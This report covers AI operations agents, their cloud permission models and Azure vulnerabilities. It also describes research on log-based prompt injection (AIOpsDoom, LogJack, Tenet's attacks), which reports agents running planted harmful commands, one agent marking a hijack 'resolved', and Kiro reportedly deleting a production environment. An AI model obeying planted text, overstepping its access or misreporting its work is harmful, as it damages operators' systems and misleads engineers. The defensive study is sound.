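IBM uses language models for a much narrower job. When a customer's software fails, IBM's support engineers receive its log files, which average about a million lines per case. *Scalable and Efficient Large-Scale Log Analysis with LLMs* (Gupta, Bhukar and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that highlights suspicious lines and leaves the diagnosis to the engineer. The tool works on uploaded files, so a mistake can mislead the engineer but can't damage the customer's systems.

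The tool groups log lines by template and gives one line from each group to small language models trained on logs. The models label the line, for example as an error or a delay, and the tool copies the labels to the rest of the group. On 170,000 lines, this cut the time needed to assign one type of label from 51 minutes to 11 seconds on ordinary processors. For a client in finance, the tool reduced 425,000 lines to 74 representative ones. Copying labels occasionally hides a line whose variable part matters, such as a status that has changed to "unreachable". On one of three test sets, copying made the label wrong for 3% of lines but corrected it for slightly more. Unfamiliar software is a bigger problem, because in the extended version of *Scalable and Efficient Large-Scale Log Analysis with LLMs* (2025), the model found on average only 66% of the lines of each type in logs from a product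 missing from its training data.

Over 15 months from March 2024, IBM's engineers used the tool on 2,394 support cases for 70 products. They answered a short survey on 565 of those cases and found the tool useful in 47% of them. Gupta and colleagues calculate from the answers that it saved 316 hours, or about eight minutes for each of the 2,394 cases. The total is rough because the engineers estimated the savings themselves and the highest option was "more than 30 minutes". Gupta and colleagues also estimate savings of $15,444 a month. That would be more than $700 for each of the 316 hours, so the estimate presumably includes cases outside the survey.

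Gupta and colleagues suggest that dissatisfied users were more likely to respond, but they also investigated the complaints. The tool was slow on very large files and sometimes crashed, and it did poorly on hardware and mainframe logs. Some of the engineers who knew a product best said they could find the problem by hand just as quickly.

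## How AWS and Microsoft limit the access of their operations agents

Google built its own agents and the gateway that checks their changes. Most companies will probably buy an agent instead, often from their cloud provider, and decide in its settings what it can reach. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells AWS DevOps Agent, which it has begun to call AWS Ops Agent in its newest documentation. Microsoft sells Azure SRE Agent for its Azure cloud. Both agents start with read-only access to the customer's infrastructure. On AWS, a person must approve every change the agent makes to that infrastructure, while Microsoft lets customers remove the approval step.

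### AWS: a role in each account

Companies usually split their AWS resources into accounts with separate permissions, so that an intruder in one doesn't automatically get into the others. AWS's *What are DevOps Agent Spaces?* explains that AWS DevOps Agent works inside an Agent Space, which determines the accounts it can reach and who can use it. The agent temporarily takes on a separate role in each connected account, and the role in the main account can take on the roles in the others. In a Kubernetes cluster, the agent has read-only access, which the customer can restrict to part of the cluster, according to AWS re:Post's *AWS DevOps Agent*. Since November 2026, customers have also been able to connect all or part of an AWS Organization, the collection of a company's accounts, according to AWS's *Document history*.

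The roles come with a read-only policy that AWS maintains. The agent also has internal limits, which apply even if the customer gives its roles more permissions. In August 2026, AWS relaxed these limits. Customers can now let the agent use everything in AWS's general read-only policy, run queries on stored files and decrypt data, according to AWS's *What's new*. They can also restrict the agent to particular services, regions or resources. But AWS warns that an agent with too little access may miss the cause of a problem when it lies in the supporting infrastructure, such as the network.

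Until August, the only changes AWS's agent could make were opening tickets and support cases. AWS then added directed actions, which are operations that an engineer explicitly asks the agent to perform. Actions that create or modify something are off by default. To allow them, a customer registers a second role and switches the feature on. AWS's ready-made policy for this role, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, permits every operation on every resource, except most operations in nine services that manage identities, accounts and sharing.

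The agent never gets all of those permissions at once. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, explains from AWS's documentation that each approval produces a temporary credential limited to the approved operation and resources. Its permissions are

usable permissions = (role's policy) ∩ (approved operation) ∩ (AWS's supported list) − (blocked operations)

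where ∩ means that all the conditions must hold. The blocked operations include deleting resources, changing the boundaries that constrain a role, and passing a role to another service, which could indirectly give the agent more power. An engineer's approval doesn't override these blocks.

### Microsoft: permission and approval are separate settings

When a customer creates an Azure SRE Agent, Azure creates a managed identity for it, which is an account that belongs to a program instead of a person. The customer gives this identity access to resource groups, which are collections of related resources within a subscription (roughly Azure's equivalent of an AWS account). The customer can also grant access to a whole subscription. Microsoft's *Manage Agent Permissions and Resources* describes two permission levels. With Reader, the default, the agent can only read, while with Privileged it can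 also restart containers or change how many servers a program uses. The agent can also investigate systems on AWS and Google Cloud, where those providers' own permissions still apply.

The run mode determines whether the agent waits for approval. In Review mode it waits, and in Autonomous mode it doesn't. Microsoft's *Run modes* stresses that the agent needs both access to a resource and clearance to act. The two settings combine as follows:

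| | Review mode | Autonomous mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reader | An administrator approves the change and lends the agent permission to make it | The agent still has to ask an administrator for permission |
| Privileged | An administrator approves, and the agent uses its own identity | The agent makes the change without waiting |

Only administrators can approve changes in Review mode, according to Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*. In its example, a manager approves a repair the agent drafted. On AWS, the person who asks for a change can also approve it, as Takayama did. That approval can catch an agent's mistake, but it wouldn't stop an intruder who had taken over an engineer's session.

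### A slow shop in three accounts

Suppose an online shop keeps its web servers, database and logs in three accounts, and its pages suddenly take four seconds to load. Each of its 20 checkout servers normally opens up to 10 connections to the database, or 200 in all. At 14:02, someone raised the limit to 50 per server, so the servers now try to open 1,000. The database accepts only 500, so customers have to wait until checkout gets a free connection.

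To find this, the agent needs read access in all three accounts:

| Account | What the agent needs to read | What it finds | What the same access might expose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web servers | Settings, metrics, recent releases | Requests waiting for a connection | The database password |
| Database | Settings, metrics, records of slow queries | All 500 connections in use | Customers' names in the queries |
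| Logs | Application logs, records of changes | The new limit, set at 14:02 | Customers' data, activity in other accounts |

On AWS, the shop could create its Agent Space in the web account and add a role in each of the other two accounts. On Azure, an administrator would give the agent's single identity reader roles on three resource groups, such as Monitoring Reader for metrics and Log Analytics Reader for logs. The investigation doesn't require access to the customers' orders or permission to change anything.

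The repair is to set the limit back to 10. AWS's agent can write a plan and carry it out in chat one stage at a time, with approval for each change. If the operation isn't on AWS's supported list, an engineer has to do it. With Reader access, Azure's agent would need an administrator. With Privileged access and Autonomous mode, it could make the change itself if its role covered that setting.

Suppose the agent misdiagnoses the incident and decides the shop needs twice as many checkout servers. Those servers would try to open 2,000 connections to a database that accepts 500, which would probably make the outage worse. An engineer could reject the change on AWS, but nobody would review it on Azure in Autonomous mode.

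According to Microsoft's *User roles*, Azure customers choose the run mode separately for each response plan (the instructions for a type of incident) but grant permissions by resource group. If the shop gave the agent Privileged access to the database for a plan that requires approval, an autonomous plan for restarting web servers would run under the same identity and could change the database too, unless another control prevented it. Hardy's solution to the confused deputy was to tie each permission to its purpose. AWS's temporary credentials come closer to this, because permission to change the connection limit doesn't include permission to add servers.

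### Why read-only access can do harm

An agent that can't change the shop's systems might still read a password that allows changes. If the web servers' settings contain the database password, anyone who obtains it through the agent may be able to connect to the database directly, where the agent's limits don't apply. If the password allowed writing, the intruder could then alter or delete orders. Keeping passwords in a separate secret store helps only if the agent has no permission to read that store and programs don't write the passwords to their logs.

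Customer data can leak even without an attacker. AWS doesn't filter personal information out of the agent's summaries, and advises customers to remove it before it reaches the logs. The shop's agent might quote a slow query containing a customer's name and address, then post its findings to a Slack channel where everyone could read them, including people with no access to the database account. AWS runs the code that its agent writes during an investigation on an isolated machine limited to read-only operations. This protects the shop's servers from changes, but the data the agent reads can still be sensitive.

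The agent can see activity in accounts that its owner didn't connect. Many companies copy activity logs from every account into one central log account. AWS re:Post's *Deploying AWS DevOps Agent in Multi-Account Enterprise Environments* recommends connecting this log account so that the agent can trace actions throughout the organization. If a shop connected the log account and two others, the agent could also see who changed the payroll system in an unconnected account, and when.

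To diagnose failures that spread, an agent needs a map of which components depend on each other. When AWS Fundamentals connected AWS's agent to an existing account with basic permissions, the agent found 1,239 relationships between resources. An intruder with that map could see which server connects to the database without having to probe the network.

Collecting this information in one place also removes a protection. Suppose a different person looks after each of the three accounts, and each has a 1% chance of having their credential stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that all three are stolen is 0.01³, or one in a million. If a single agent has access to all three accounts and the same 1% risk, the chance that a thief gets into all of them is one in a hundred. The real difference is smaller, because the same attack often hits several employees and some administrators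 already have access to everything. The shop could reduce the risk by giving the log account's role access only to the logs of the programs it wants to investigate, but the agent would then miss some causes.

### Own identity or borrowed permissions

Both agents normally investigate under their own identities, so they can start work when an alert arrives at night, and the company can revoke their access without locking out an employee. Investigators can also tell the agents' queries from an engineer's, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends.

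People may use the agent to get around their own permissions. A junior engineer who can't open the database account could ask the agent which customers appear in the slow queries. If the agent answers, it acts as a confused deputy, using its own access on behalf of someone who lacks it. AWS guards against one version of this problem by letting only Agent Spaces in the AWS customer's own account use the agent's role. This keeps out other AWS customers, but the junior engineer can still ask the agent. To prevent that, the shop would have to limit who can use the Agent Space, or create separate spaces with access to different accounts.

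When Azure's agent lacks permission for a change, it can temporarily use an administrator's permissions. Microsoft calls this acting on behalf of the user and says the agent returns to its own identity once the operation is complete. The agent then has no standing permission to make changes, so an intruder can't use one between incidents. It also can't do anything the administrator couldn't.

An administrator usually has far more permissions than one repair requires. If an agent borrows all of them, a wrong command might affect systems unrelated to the incident. Amazon's coding agent Kiro, for example, had inherited an engineer's permissions in a disputed outage in December 2025. Borrowing permissions also delays repairs when no administrator is awake, and unless the agent keeps its own record, it can be hard to tell afterwards whether the person or the agent chose a command.

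AWS's directed actions combine the two approaches. The agent uses its own role, but only for the operation an engineer has approved, and AWS's audit log names that engineer. This gives the agent less access than borrowing an administrator's full permissions would, but it still depends on the engineer understanding the change. AWS's chat also uses the operator's own permissions in some way, so not everything the agent does works this way.

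### Two flaws in Azure SRE Agent

In April 2026, Microsoft disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-32173, that had let outsiders watch other companies' Azure SRE Agents. The gateway that carries the agent's messages checked that a visitor had a valid Microsoft sign-in, but not that the visitor belonged to the company using the agent, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-29903 · Microsoft · Azure Sre Agent* (2026). An outsider could see engineers' chats and the agent's reasoning, commands and tool calls, including any credentials that appeared in them.

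Enclave published the details on April 20. PointGuard AI's *A Token Gap Let Outsiders Eavesdrop on Azure's SRE Agent (CVE-2026-32173)* reports that the attack required only a free Azure account, a predictable web address and about 15 lines of Python. The researchers watched an agent return deployment credentials for live web applications, which an attacker can often use to replace an application's code. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything.

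Microsoft's record, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-32173* (2026), rates the flaw's severity at 8.6 out of 10. STAR Labs' *Azure SRE Agent* (2026) lists it at 7.5 because that score is calculated as if the harm stays within the flawed component. STAR Labs also lists the flaw as not exploited. Both scores count only the loss of confidential data because the flaw itself didn't let anyone change anything, although a leaked deployment credential could have allowed changes.

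Review mode wouldn't have helped, because the outsider wasn't asking the agent to do anything. Even a company that had set every permission correctly was exposed, although limiting the agent's access would have reduced what it could leak.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-62830, was more severe. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-62830* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's record of August 6, which gives the flaw a severity score of 9.9 out of 10. A missing authorization check let someone who already had limited access gain more. The score reflects potential serious harm to the confidentiality and integrity of data and the availability of systems, including beyond the agent. The record indicates that Microsoft had a fix and that nobody had demonstrated a working attack. Microsoft's description doesn't identify the missing check, so it is unclear whether, for example, someone allowed only to view investigations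 could have used the agent to make changes.

No public advisory appears to describe a comparable flaw in AWS DevOps Agent. AWS's *CVE-2026-87912 and CVE-2026-87913* (2026) concerns a plugin for AWS Security Agent, a separate product that reviews code. The plugin did not check who owned a storage location, which might have let attackers obtain a customer's source code and any credentials in it. The lack of an advisory for the operations agent is weak evidence that it is safe, since researchers may not have looked as closely or may not have published what they found.

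### What outsiders have tested

Takayama tried AWS's directed actions on two staged failures. In the first, Takayama deleted the firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent investigated and drafted a plan to restore the rule, and the second role's policy permitted the change. But the operation wasn't on AWS's supported list, so the agent couldn't carry it out. In the second, a network route was missing. The agent asked to add it, Takayama approved, and the application recovered after the agent added the route.

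These trials confirm that the supported list can block a change the role allows, and that the approval step works in an ordinary case. The blocked change was the right repair, so the restriction can also stop the agent from fixing a fault. Takayama did not try to make the agent delete something or act without approval, so the only evidence here for those protections is AWS's documentation.

Other outside checks have been narrower. Classmethod's *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026* (2026) found that the agent's default policy gave it read-only access to the newest services it covered. In a separate test, Classmethod found that two users of the same Agent Space shared the agent's instructions and memories, so a bad instruction from one engineer could affect a colleague's investigation.

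Enclave's test is the only one of these in which researchers attacked a product's defences. They found that Microsoft had failed to isolate its customers from one another. Microsoft fixed that flaw, but the fix doesn't show whether the approval rules or user roles would withstand a similar attack.

A company's security review can also become outdated quickly. In June 2026, AWS's security page still listed the agent's inability to modify resources as a protection against malicious instructions. A company that approved the agent on that basis would have needed to check its settings again in August, when AWS added directed actions, and in November, when AWS expanded those actions for GitHub, PagerDuty and some other connected services.

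## Experiments with misleading text planted in logs

Permissions limit what an operations agent can do, but its actions within those limits depend on what it reads, including log text written by people outside the company. Researchers have planted false explanations in logs to test whether agents would accept them. In 90% of trials in one experiment, agents adopted the harmful repair that the planted text suggested. Most of these tests used laboratory agents on staged systems, so the rates may differ in production.

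### How strangers' words get into logs

Outsiders supply some of the variable parts of a log message. If a visitor to the hypothetical shop mistypes a user name, the log might read:

```
14:05:31 WARN login-03 login failed, unknown user "jsmiht"
```

Visitors to a website can put text in its logs, because a program may record what they type into a box, even a whole sentence. Programs record the most detail when something fails, because engineers need to know which input caused the failure. An agent investigating an incident looks for these messages. Traces can also contain visitors' text, since they often include the web addresses that visitors requested. Metrics are mostly numbers, but a visitor can still raise an error count by causing errors.

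Nothing has malfunctioned in this example, because somebody did type that name. Companies already check log formats to stop attackers from forging whole lines, but a planted sentence doesn't change the format.

An engineer would probably see that quoted text in a log entry came from a visitor. A language model may treat that text as evidence about the fault or as advice on fixing it. If it follows the advice, it becomes a confused deputy, using its own access on the visitor's behalf. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that records of attempted break-ins are especially unreliable because the intruder wrote part of them.

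### Why a false explanation works when an open command fails

In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (USENIX Security 2026), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues describe AIOpsDoom, a program they built to plant text in an application's telemetry automatically. They assume the attacker can use only the parts of the application open to any visitor, and doesn't know which agent or model the company uses or what its programs record. They also assume the company hasn't prepared for this kind of attack.

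They tested it on three demonstration applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. They ran each application with two agent designs and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The agents could read telemetry and run commands. The planted text suggested one of three harmful repairs: installing software from an untrusted source, returning to a version with known security flaws, or weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for a total of 180 trials.

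An attack counted as successful if the agent's final repair matched the planted one, whether the agent carried it out or only recommended it. Another language model judged the match, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgments they checked by hand. The success rate was 90% overall. It was lowest for the hotel service, at 82%, because outsiders could influence only the web addresses in its traces, and the encoding of those addresses garbled the planted text. Attacks succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 96% of the time against the older GPT-4o.

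The researchers then replaced the false explanations with ten standard prompt injections, which openly tell a model to drop its instructions and do something else. They used the setting where the attack had been easiest and switched off OpenAI's safeguards so they wouldn't block the text first. None of the commands worked. The agent recognised an attack in 54% of these trials, ignored the text in 43%, and ran out of steps in the rest.

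An open command planted in a log conflicts with the agent's task, and developers train models to refuse such commands. A false explanation offers the cause and repair the agent is looking for, so the agent only has to accept weak evidence. Agents also do this when there is no attacker. On Cloud-OpsBench, many stopped investigating once they had found a revealing error message. Stopping early usually does no harm if the message is genuine, but if an attacker wrote it, the agent may accept the attacker's false diagnosis.

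Agents also made the planted explanations more convincing. In one trial, the agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the planted text hadn't mentioned, and included it in its report. An engineer who checked the version number would find it correct and might trust the rest of the report more.

The applications had no real fault during these trials. AIOpsDoom caused the errors that set off the alert, so there was no evidence of a genuine failure to contradict the planted explanation. In a real outage there would be, and the attack might succeed less often. The attack also works without an alert. When the researchers had the agent inspect the systems on a schedule, using the design and model that had been most resistant, it still adopted the planted repair in 11 of 15 runs.

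### Removing strangers' words before the agent reads them

The same researchers propose a defence called AIOpsShield. It replaces everything an outsider could have written, harmless or not, before the agent sees it, and does not try to recognise attacks.

Before the agent is deployed, AIOpsShield sends a unique marker through every public input it can find in the application, then searches the telemetry for the marker to learn where an outsider's text could appear. A language model then writes a template for each message that contained the marker, to separate the outsider's text from the rest. The social network needed 84 templates, the shop 132 and the hotel service 12.

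When the agent later requests logs, AIOpsShield replaces the outsider's part with a label. The shop's failed login would become:

```
14:05:31 WARN login-03 login failed, unknown user "User#12"
```

The same name always gets the same label, so the agent can still see whether one user caused 500 errors or 500 users caused one each. The original log stays unchanged for engineers to read.

With AIOpsShield in place, none of the earlier attacks succeeded. To test whether the defence hurt normal performance, the researchers ran an agent without any attack on 12 tasks, three times each. It succeeded in 18 of the 36 runs without the defence and 17 of the 36 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

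The defence could impair the agent's diagnosis more than this test showed. The agent never solved five of the 12 tasks in either condition, so the defence couldn't make those results worse. All 12 tasks came from two kinds of fault, a wrong network port and a missing database user, and neither depends on what visitors type. Suppose an unusual character in a discount code crashes the shop's checkout program. The agent would see that every crash involved "Code#7" but not the character that caused them, so an engineer would have to look at the original log.

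AIOpsShield also protects only the messages it has found. If the search misses an input, or a new release of the shop records something new, strangers' text can reach the agent again. The company has an advantage in this search because it can read its own source code, which an outsider usually can't. Some messages are too irregular for a template to describe, and Pasquini and colleagues advise people to check the templates that the model writes. AIOpsShield doesn't clean support tickets, web pages or other tools, which may also contain strangers' text.

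### LogJack: eight models and 42 texts

Pasquini and colleagues tested two models from one company. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) compared eight models from seven companies in April 2026, using 32 attack texts and 10 harmless controls. The texts looked like ordinary records from Amazon's cloud, such as error reports and software build output. The attacks were meant to make the agent run a harmful command, such as one to grant someone extra permissions, copy data out or run a stranger's program. The controls described realistic errors, and some included repairs that engineers had already completed.

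The agent had three tools for reading and two for running commands. The harness recorded each command without executing it. Shah ran every text five times, which gives 160 attack trials and 50 harmless trials for each model. In the main condition, the instructions allowed the agent to investigate and fix problems. In another, they required it to report its findings without making repairs.

| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs | Ran the planted command when told only to report |
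| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

The first column counts only trials in which the agent's first dangerous command matched the planted one exactly. The second also counts trials in which the model came up with a dangerous command itself. Gemini ran some dangerous command in 88% of attack trials but only 2% of harmless ones, so the planted text affected it far more often than the first column shows. In one case, Gemini identified a text as suspicious and removed a web address that would have received stolen data, but still ran the rest of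 the command, which changed a production setting.

Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands slightly more often on the harmless texts (18%) than on the attacks (15.6%), so the planted text may not explain most of its dangerous commands. Some models apparently treat a repair described in a log as something they should do, even if an engineer has already done it, so they can damage a system even when no one is attacking it.

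Obvious attacks were easier to resist. GPT-4o rejected one text with a blatant override marker in all five trials, but followed another, which cited an invented company procedure, every time. Devstral justified running a planted command on the grounds that the logs documented it as the solution.

Shah argues that noticing an attack and resisting it are separate abilities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the attack in 115 of 160 trials and ran a dangerous command in 31. The published totals don't prove Shah's claim, because those 31 trials could all be among the 45 in which the model didn't notice the attack. The Gemini case is better evidence, since the model recognised the problem and acted anyway.

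Telling the agent only to report worked well for seven of the eight models. But the agent still had tools for running commands, and Llama used them to run the planted command in 30% of trials. Such an instruction makes harmful actions less likely but does not rule them out.

Shah also ran the texts through commercial filters meant to detect prompt injection. Microsoft's caught 1 of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none. ProtectAI's caught 1 and wrongly flagged a harmless text. Amazon's doesn't inspect the results of tool calls. The filters caught the same attacks once Shah removed the surrounding log format, so the timestamps and service names seem to have made the text look legitimate. Pasquini and colleagues had similar results with false explanations. Two of the three detectors they tested missed all of them, and the third missed 85%.

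LogJack has some weaknesses. Shah wrote all the texts by hand, and the program that decided which commands were dangerous used simple text patterns that nobody had validated. The agents could run any command, whereas a company might restrict its own agent much more. Sonnet scored 0 out of 160, but the true rate on texts like these could still be as high as 2.3%, and other kinds of text might work much better.

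### Tests on commercial agents

In June 2026, Tenet Security, which sells protection for AI agents, tested popular coding agents by planting false reports in Sentry, a service that collects errors from applications. Sentry has to accept reports from visitors' browsers, so a stranger can submit one. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the attack worked in 85% of attempts across agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents followed the planted text even when their instructions said to ignore untrusted data. Sentry added a filter for the text Tenet had used, according to Deeba in *Agentjacking*, but Tenet considers a general fix difficult because the problem lies in how agents treat the output of their tools.

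*“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (Coker, 2026) describes a related attack that Tenet presented in August. It targeted agents connected to Cloudflare, whose firewall protects websites. When the firewall blocks a harmful request, it records the request word for word. An agent that reviewed the blocked requests followed text planted in one of them and changed the company's domain settings so that an attacker could receive its web traffic and email. The agent then reported the issue as resolved.

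This attack succeeded in 90% of attempts against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, according to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*. The same model never ran a planted command on LogJack. The tests differed in harness, tools and the wording of the planted text, any of which could explain the difference. Shah fixed the texts in advance, whereas a real attacker can revise them. In a separate laboratory test, Tenet had one AI session write attacks on another, and each refusal helped the first session find wording that the second would accept, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*. A model's score on a fixed set of texts is therefore a poor predictor of how it will do against an attacker who keeps trying.

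Tenet's figures also need some caution because the company profits from concern about these attacks, and the press reports don't give the number of attempts behind the 90% or the agents' exact configuration. The agents were mostly coding agents that an engineer had asked to look at errors, and neither Tenet nor Shah tested AWS DevOps Agent or Azure SRE Agent.

Newer models may do better. GPT-4.1 resisted more often than GPT-4o, and the two Claude models had the lowest rates on LogJack. But no comparable results appear to be public for the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders cannot tell how much the risk has fallen.

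Planted text can also pass from one agent to another. In Tenet's test, Seer, Sentry's agent for analysing errors, read a false report and presented the planted repair as its own finding. A coding agent that relied on Seer then ran the attacker's code. The message from Seer did not show that the advice had come from an outsider.

### Read-only agents can still mislead people

An agent that can't run commands may still give its readers a false account of what happened, even though it can't carry out a planted repair. Pandey and Bhujang tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, as an assistant for security staff. It had no tools and received one log record at a time, which it had to label, summarise or use to recommend a response. Each test used 200 records, and the researchers planted text in the 120 that described attacks.

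Planted text that ordered the model to ignore earlier instructions never got it to label an attack as harmless, but text that falsely claimed to come from the company's own security team did in 68% of cases. Summaries were even easier to manipulate. When the planted text imitated the structure of the surrounding data, 96% of the summaries left out the attack, played it down or wrongly concluded that no action was needed. Hardly any of these summaries explicitly called the event harmless, so a program that looked for that word would have missed nearly all the misleading ones.

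The researchers then tried three defences. The first marked each log field as untrusted data. The second kept those marks and also removed suspicious phrases. The third kept the marks but instead restricted the model to a few prepared answers. The planted text's average success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with restricted answers, the lowest of the three. That average includes two kinds of planted text that almost never worked. For the other two kinds, the rate fell from about 50% to 24%.

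Restricting the model to fixed labels didn't always help. When the planted text falsely claimed authority, the model mislabelled 33% of attacks with fixed labels, compared with 15% when the researchers had only marked the fields as untrusted. Fixed labels prevent the model from writing something unexpected, but it can still choose the wrong one.

A larger agent that can run its own queries might notice that other records contradict the planted text, but GPT-4o-mini could not check other records in this experiment. The experiment still shows why read-only access is an incomplete defence. Security staff may not respond to an attack that a summary leaves out, and an engineer who reads a false diagnosis may carry out the harmful repair by hand.

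### Which defences hold when the model is fooled

For planted text to cause a harmful change, it has to get through several stages:

P(harm) = P(text reaches the model) × P(model believes it) × P(system permits the action) × P(person approves it)

Each probability assumes that the earlier stages have already gone wrong. If the agent acts without approval, the last one is 1.

Filters and better models make planted text less likely to reach the model and mislead it, but an attacker can try again. If each text still has an independent 5% chance of doing both, an attacker who tries 50 different texts has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of misleading the model at least once. If the agent has no permission to take the action the attacker wants, the chance that the attack succeeds is zero, however many texts the attacker tries.

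#### Filters and cleaning

Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, had much better results with a filter than Shah did. Their filter uses a language model to check what goes into the main model and what comes out. It raised the share of 200 attack texts caught from 25% to 94.5% and wrongly blocked only one of 1,000 harmless log lines. It also raised the median time per request from 0.31 seconds to 14 seconds, so an agent that makes 30 requests during an outage would take about seven minutes instead of nine seconds. Adding a small, fast model as a first check reduced the share of attacks caught to 58%.

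The 94.5% figure probably overstates how well the filter would handle false explanations. For their attacks, the researchers took texts written to make chatbots misbehave from public collections and put them into log messages. Those texts contain requests for something forbidden, whereas a false explanation looks like an ordinary diagnosis. The detectors that Pasquini and colleagues tried missed almost all false explanations.

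AIOpsShield is more dependable where it applies, because it removes strangers' text without having to judge it. It gives a persuasive sentence the same label as a misspelled name. This can prevent the model from being fooled, but it offers no protection if some text gets past it.

#### Read-only tools

An agent with only read-only tools can't change the company's systems, even if the model is completely fooled. The agent's tools and account must enforce this restriction, because an instruction isn't enough: Llama didn't follow one on LogJack. Shah recommends this restriction as the first layer of defence.

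A read-only agent can still leak data if it can send messages or open web pages. Planted text might cause it to include a password from the logs in a request to an outside address. Tenet therefore recommends blocking outgoing network connections by default, which also prevents the agent from downloading an attacker's program. An operations agent needs to reach few outside addresses, so a company could allow those individually.

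#### Checks on commands

An agent that makes repairs must be able to change systems, but it doesn't have to write its own commands. Koutidis and colleagues' system responds to security alerts. Its model chooses from a short list of actions, such as blocking a network address or stopping a program, and supplies a detail such as the address. Ordinary software checks that the detail has the right form and inserts it into a command prewritten by the developers. In a live test with simulated attacks, the model sometimes chose the wrong target or an unsuitable action, and these checks stopped the commands before they reached any machine. Google's Actus and AWS's list of supported operations restrict their agents in a similar way.

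These checks still work when planted text misleads the model, but they stop only the actions that the rules exclude. For example, planted text could lead the model to classify the shop's payment company as an attacker and output a request to block its network address. Because the address is valid, the checks would allow the block, and every purchase would fail. The shop would need a separate rule listing addresses that the agent must never block.

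Rollbacks are harder to restrict because they are one of the most common legitimate repairs. Returning to a version with known security flaws had the highest success rate of the repairs Pasquini and colleagues planted, at 93%. A rule that permits all rollbacks would permit this one, so a better rule would allow only versions that the shop has run recently and that have no known serious flaws. The agent could then restore version 41 of checkout but couldn't install a ten-year-old database.

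Checking commands that a model has written freely is less reliable. Shah found that scanning them catches some attacks, because dangerous commands often contain recognisable patterns. But there are many ways to write the same command, and a harmful change to a setting can look like a routine one. Shah proposes approving reads automatically, asking a person about changes, and blocking shell commands and permission changes altogether.

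#### Human approval

Requiring an engineer's approval also works when the model is fooled, provided the engineer isn't fooled too. None of these experiments tested whether engineers would be. AIOpsDoom's false explanations resemble common repairs, and the agent may have added correct details that make them more believable. An engineer woken at 3 a.m. because customers can't pay may well approve a repair that is plausible but wrong.

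In most published systems, a repair suggested by text planted in the logs would reach the servers only if a person carried it out. Zhao and colleagues examined 22 operations systems that use language models. Fourteen only gave advice, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes.

Engineers would be more likely to notice a planted repair if the report showed the source of each piece of evidence. Pandey and Bhujang recommend keeping the source of every field visible and requiring the model to cite the fields that support its conclusion. An engineer could then see that the only evidence for downgrading the database was a sentence somebody had typed into a login box.

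## The AWS Cost Explorer outage of December 2025

An agent can choose a harmful repair even if nobody has tried to trick it. In mid-December 2025, AWS's Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, stopped working in a region in mainland China. An engineer had been using Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes. The outage was small. The Financial Times's sources said the agent had made a drastic decision, while Amazon blamed an engineer's permissions.

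### What is agreed

Amazon launched Kiro in July 2025. It is mainly a tool for writing software, but it can also run commands and send requests to AWS, so engineers can use it to change running systems.

On February 20, 2026, an Amazon spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that an outage in December had interrupted "a single service used for cost management". The outage affected one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. In a blog post, Amazon said that computing, storage and databases had kept working and that no customers had contacted the company about the interruption. Amazon acknowledged that AI tools were involved but called this a coincidence.

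Amazon has not published its internal postmortem, so outsiders don't know what the engineer was trying to fix, which commands Kiro ran or how many customers lost the service.

### The newspaper's account and Amazon's reply

According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four unnamed people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours.

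An environment is the set of servers, settings and connections in which a program runs. Rebuilding one from scratch is a common repair for test systems because it can remove a fault nobody has located. In production, customers may have no service until the rebuild finishes. Quinn (2026), a consultant on AWS costs, writes in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Kiro rebuilt the environment through CloudFormation, AWS's tool for creating environments from a written description. Quinn gives no source for that detail.

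The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its agents as extensions of the people operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required. One senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and called the result "entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role. The engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action, and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. In its blog post, Amazon called the interruption brief but didn't give a different duration, and it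 neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had chosen to delete the environment.

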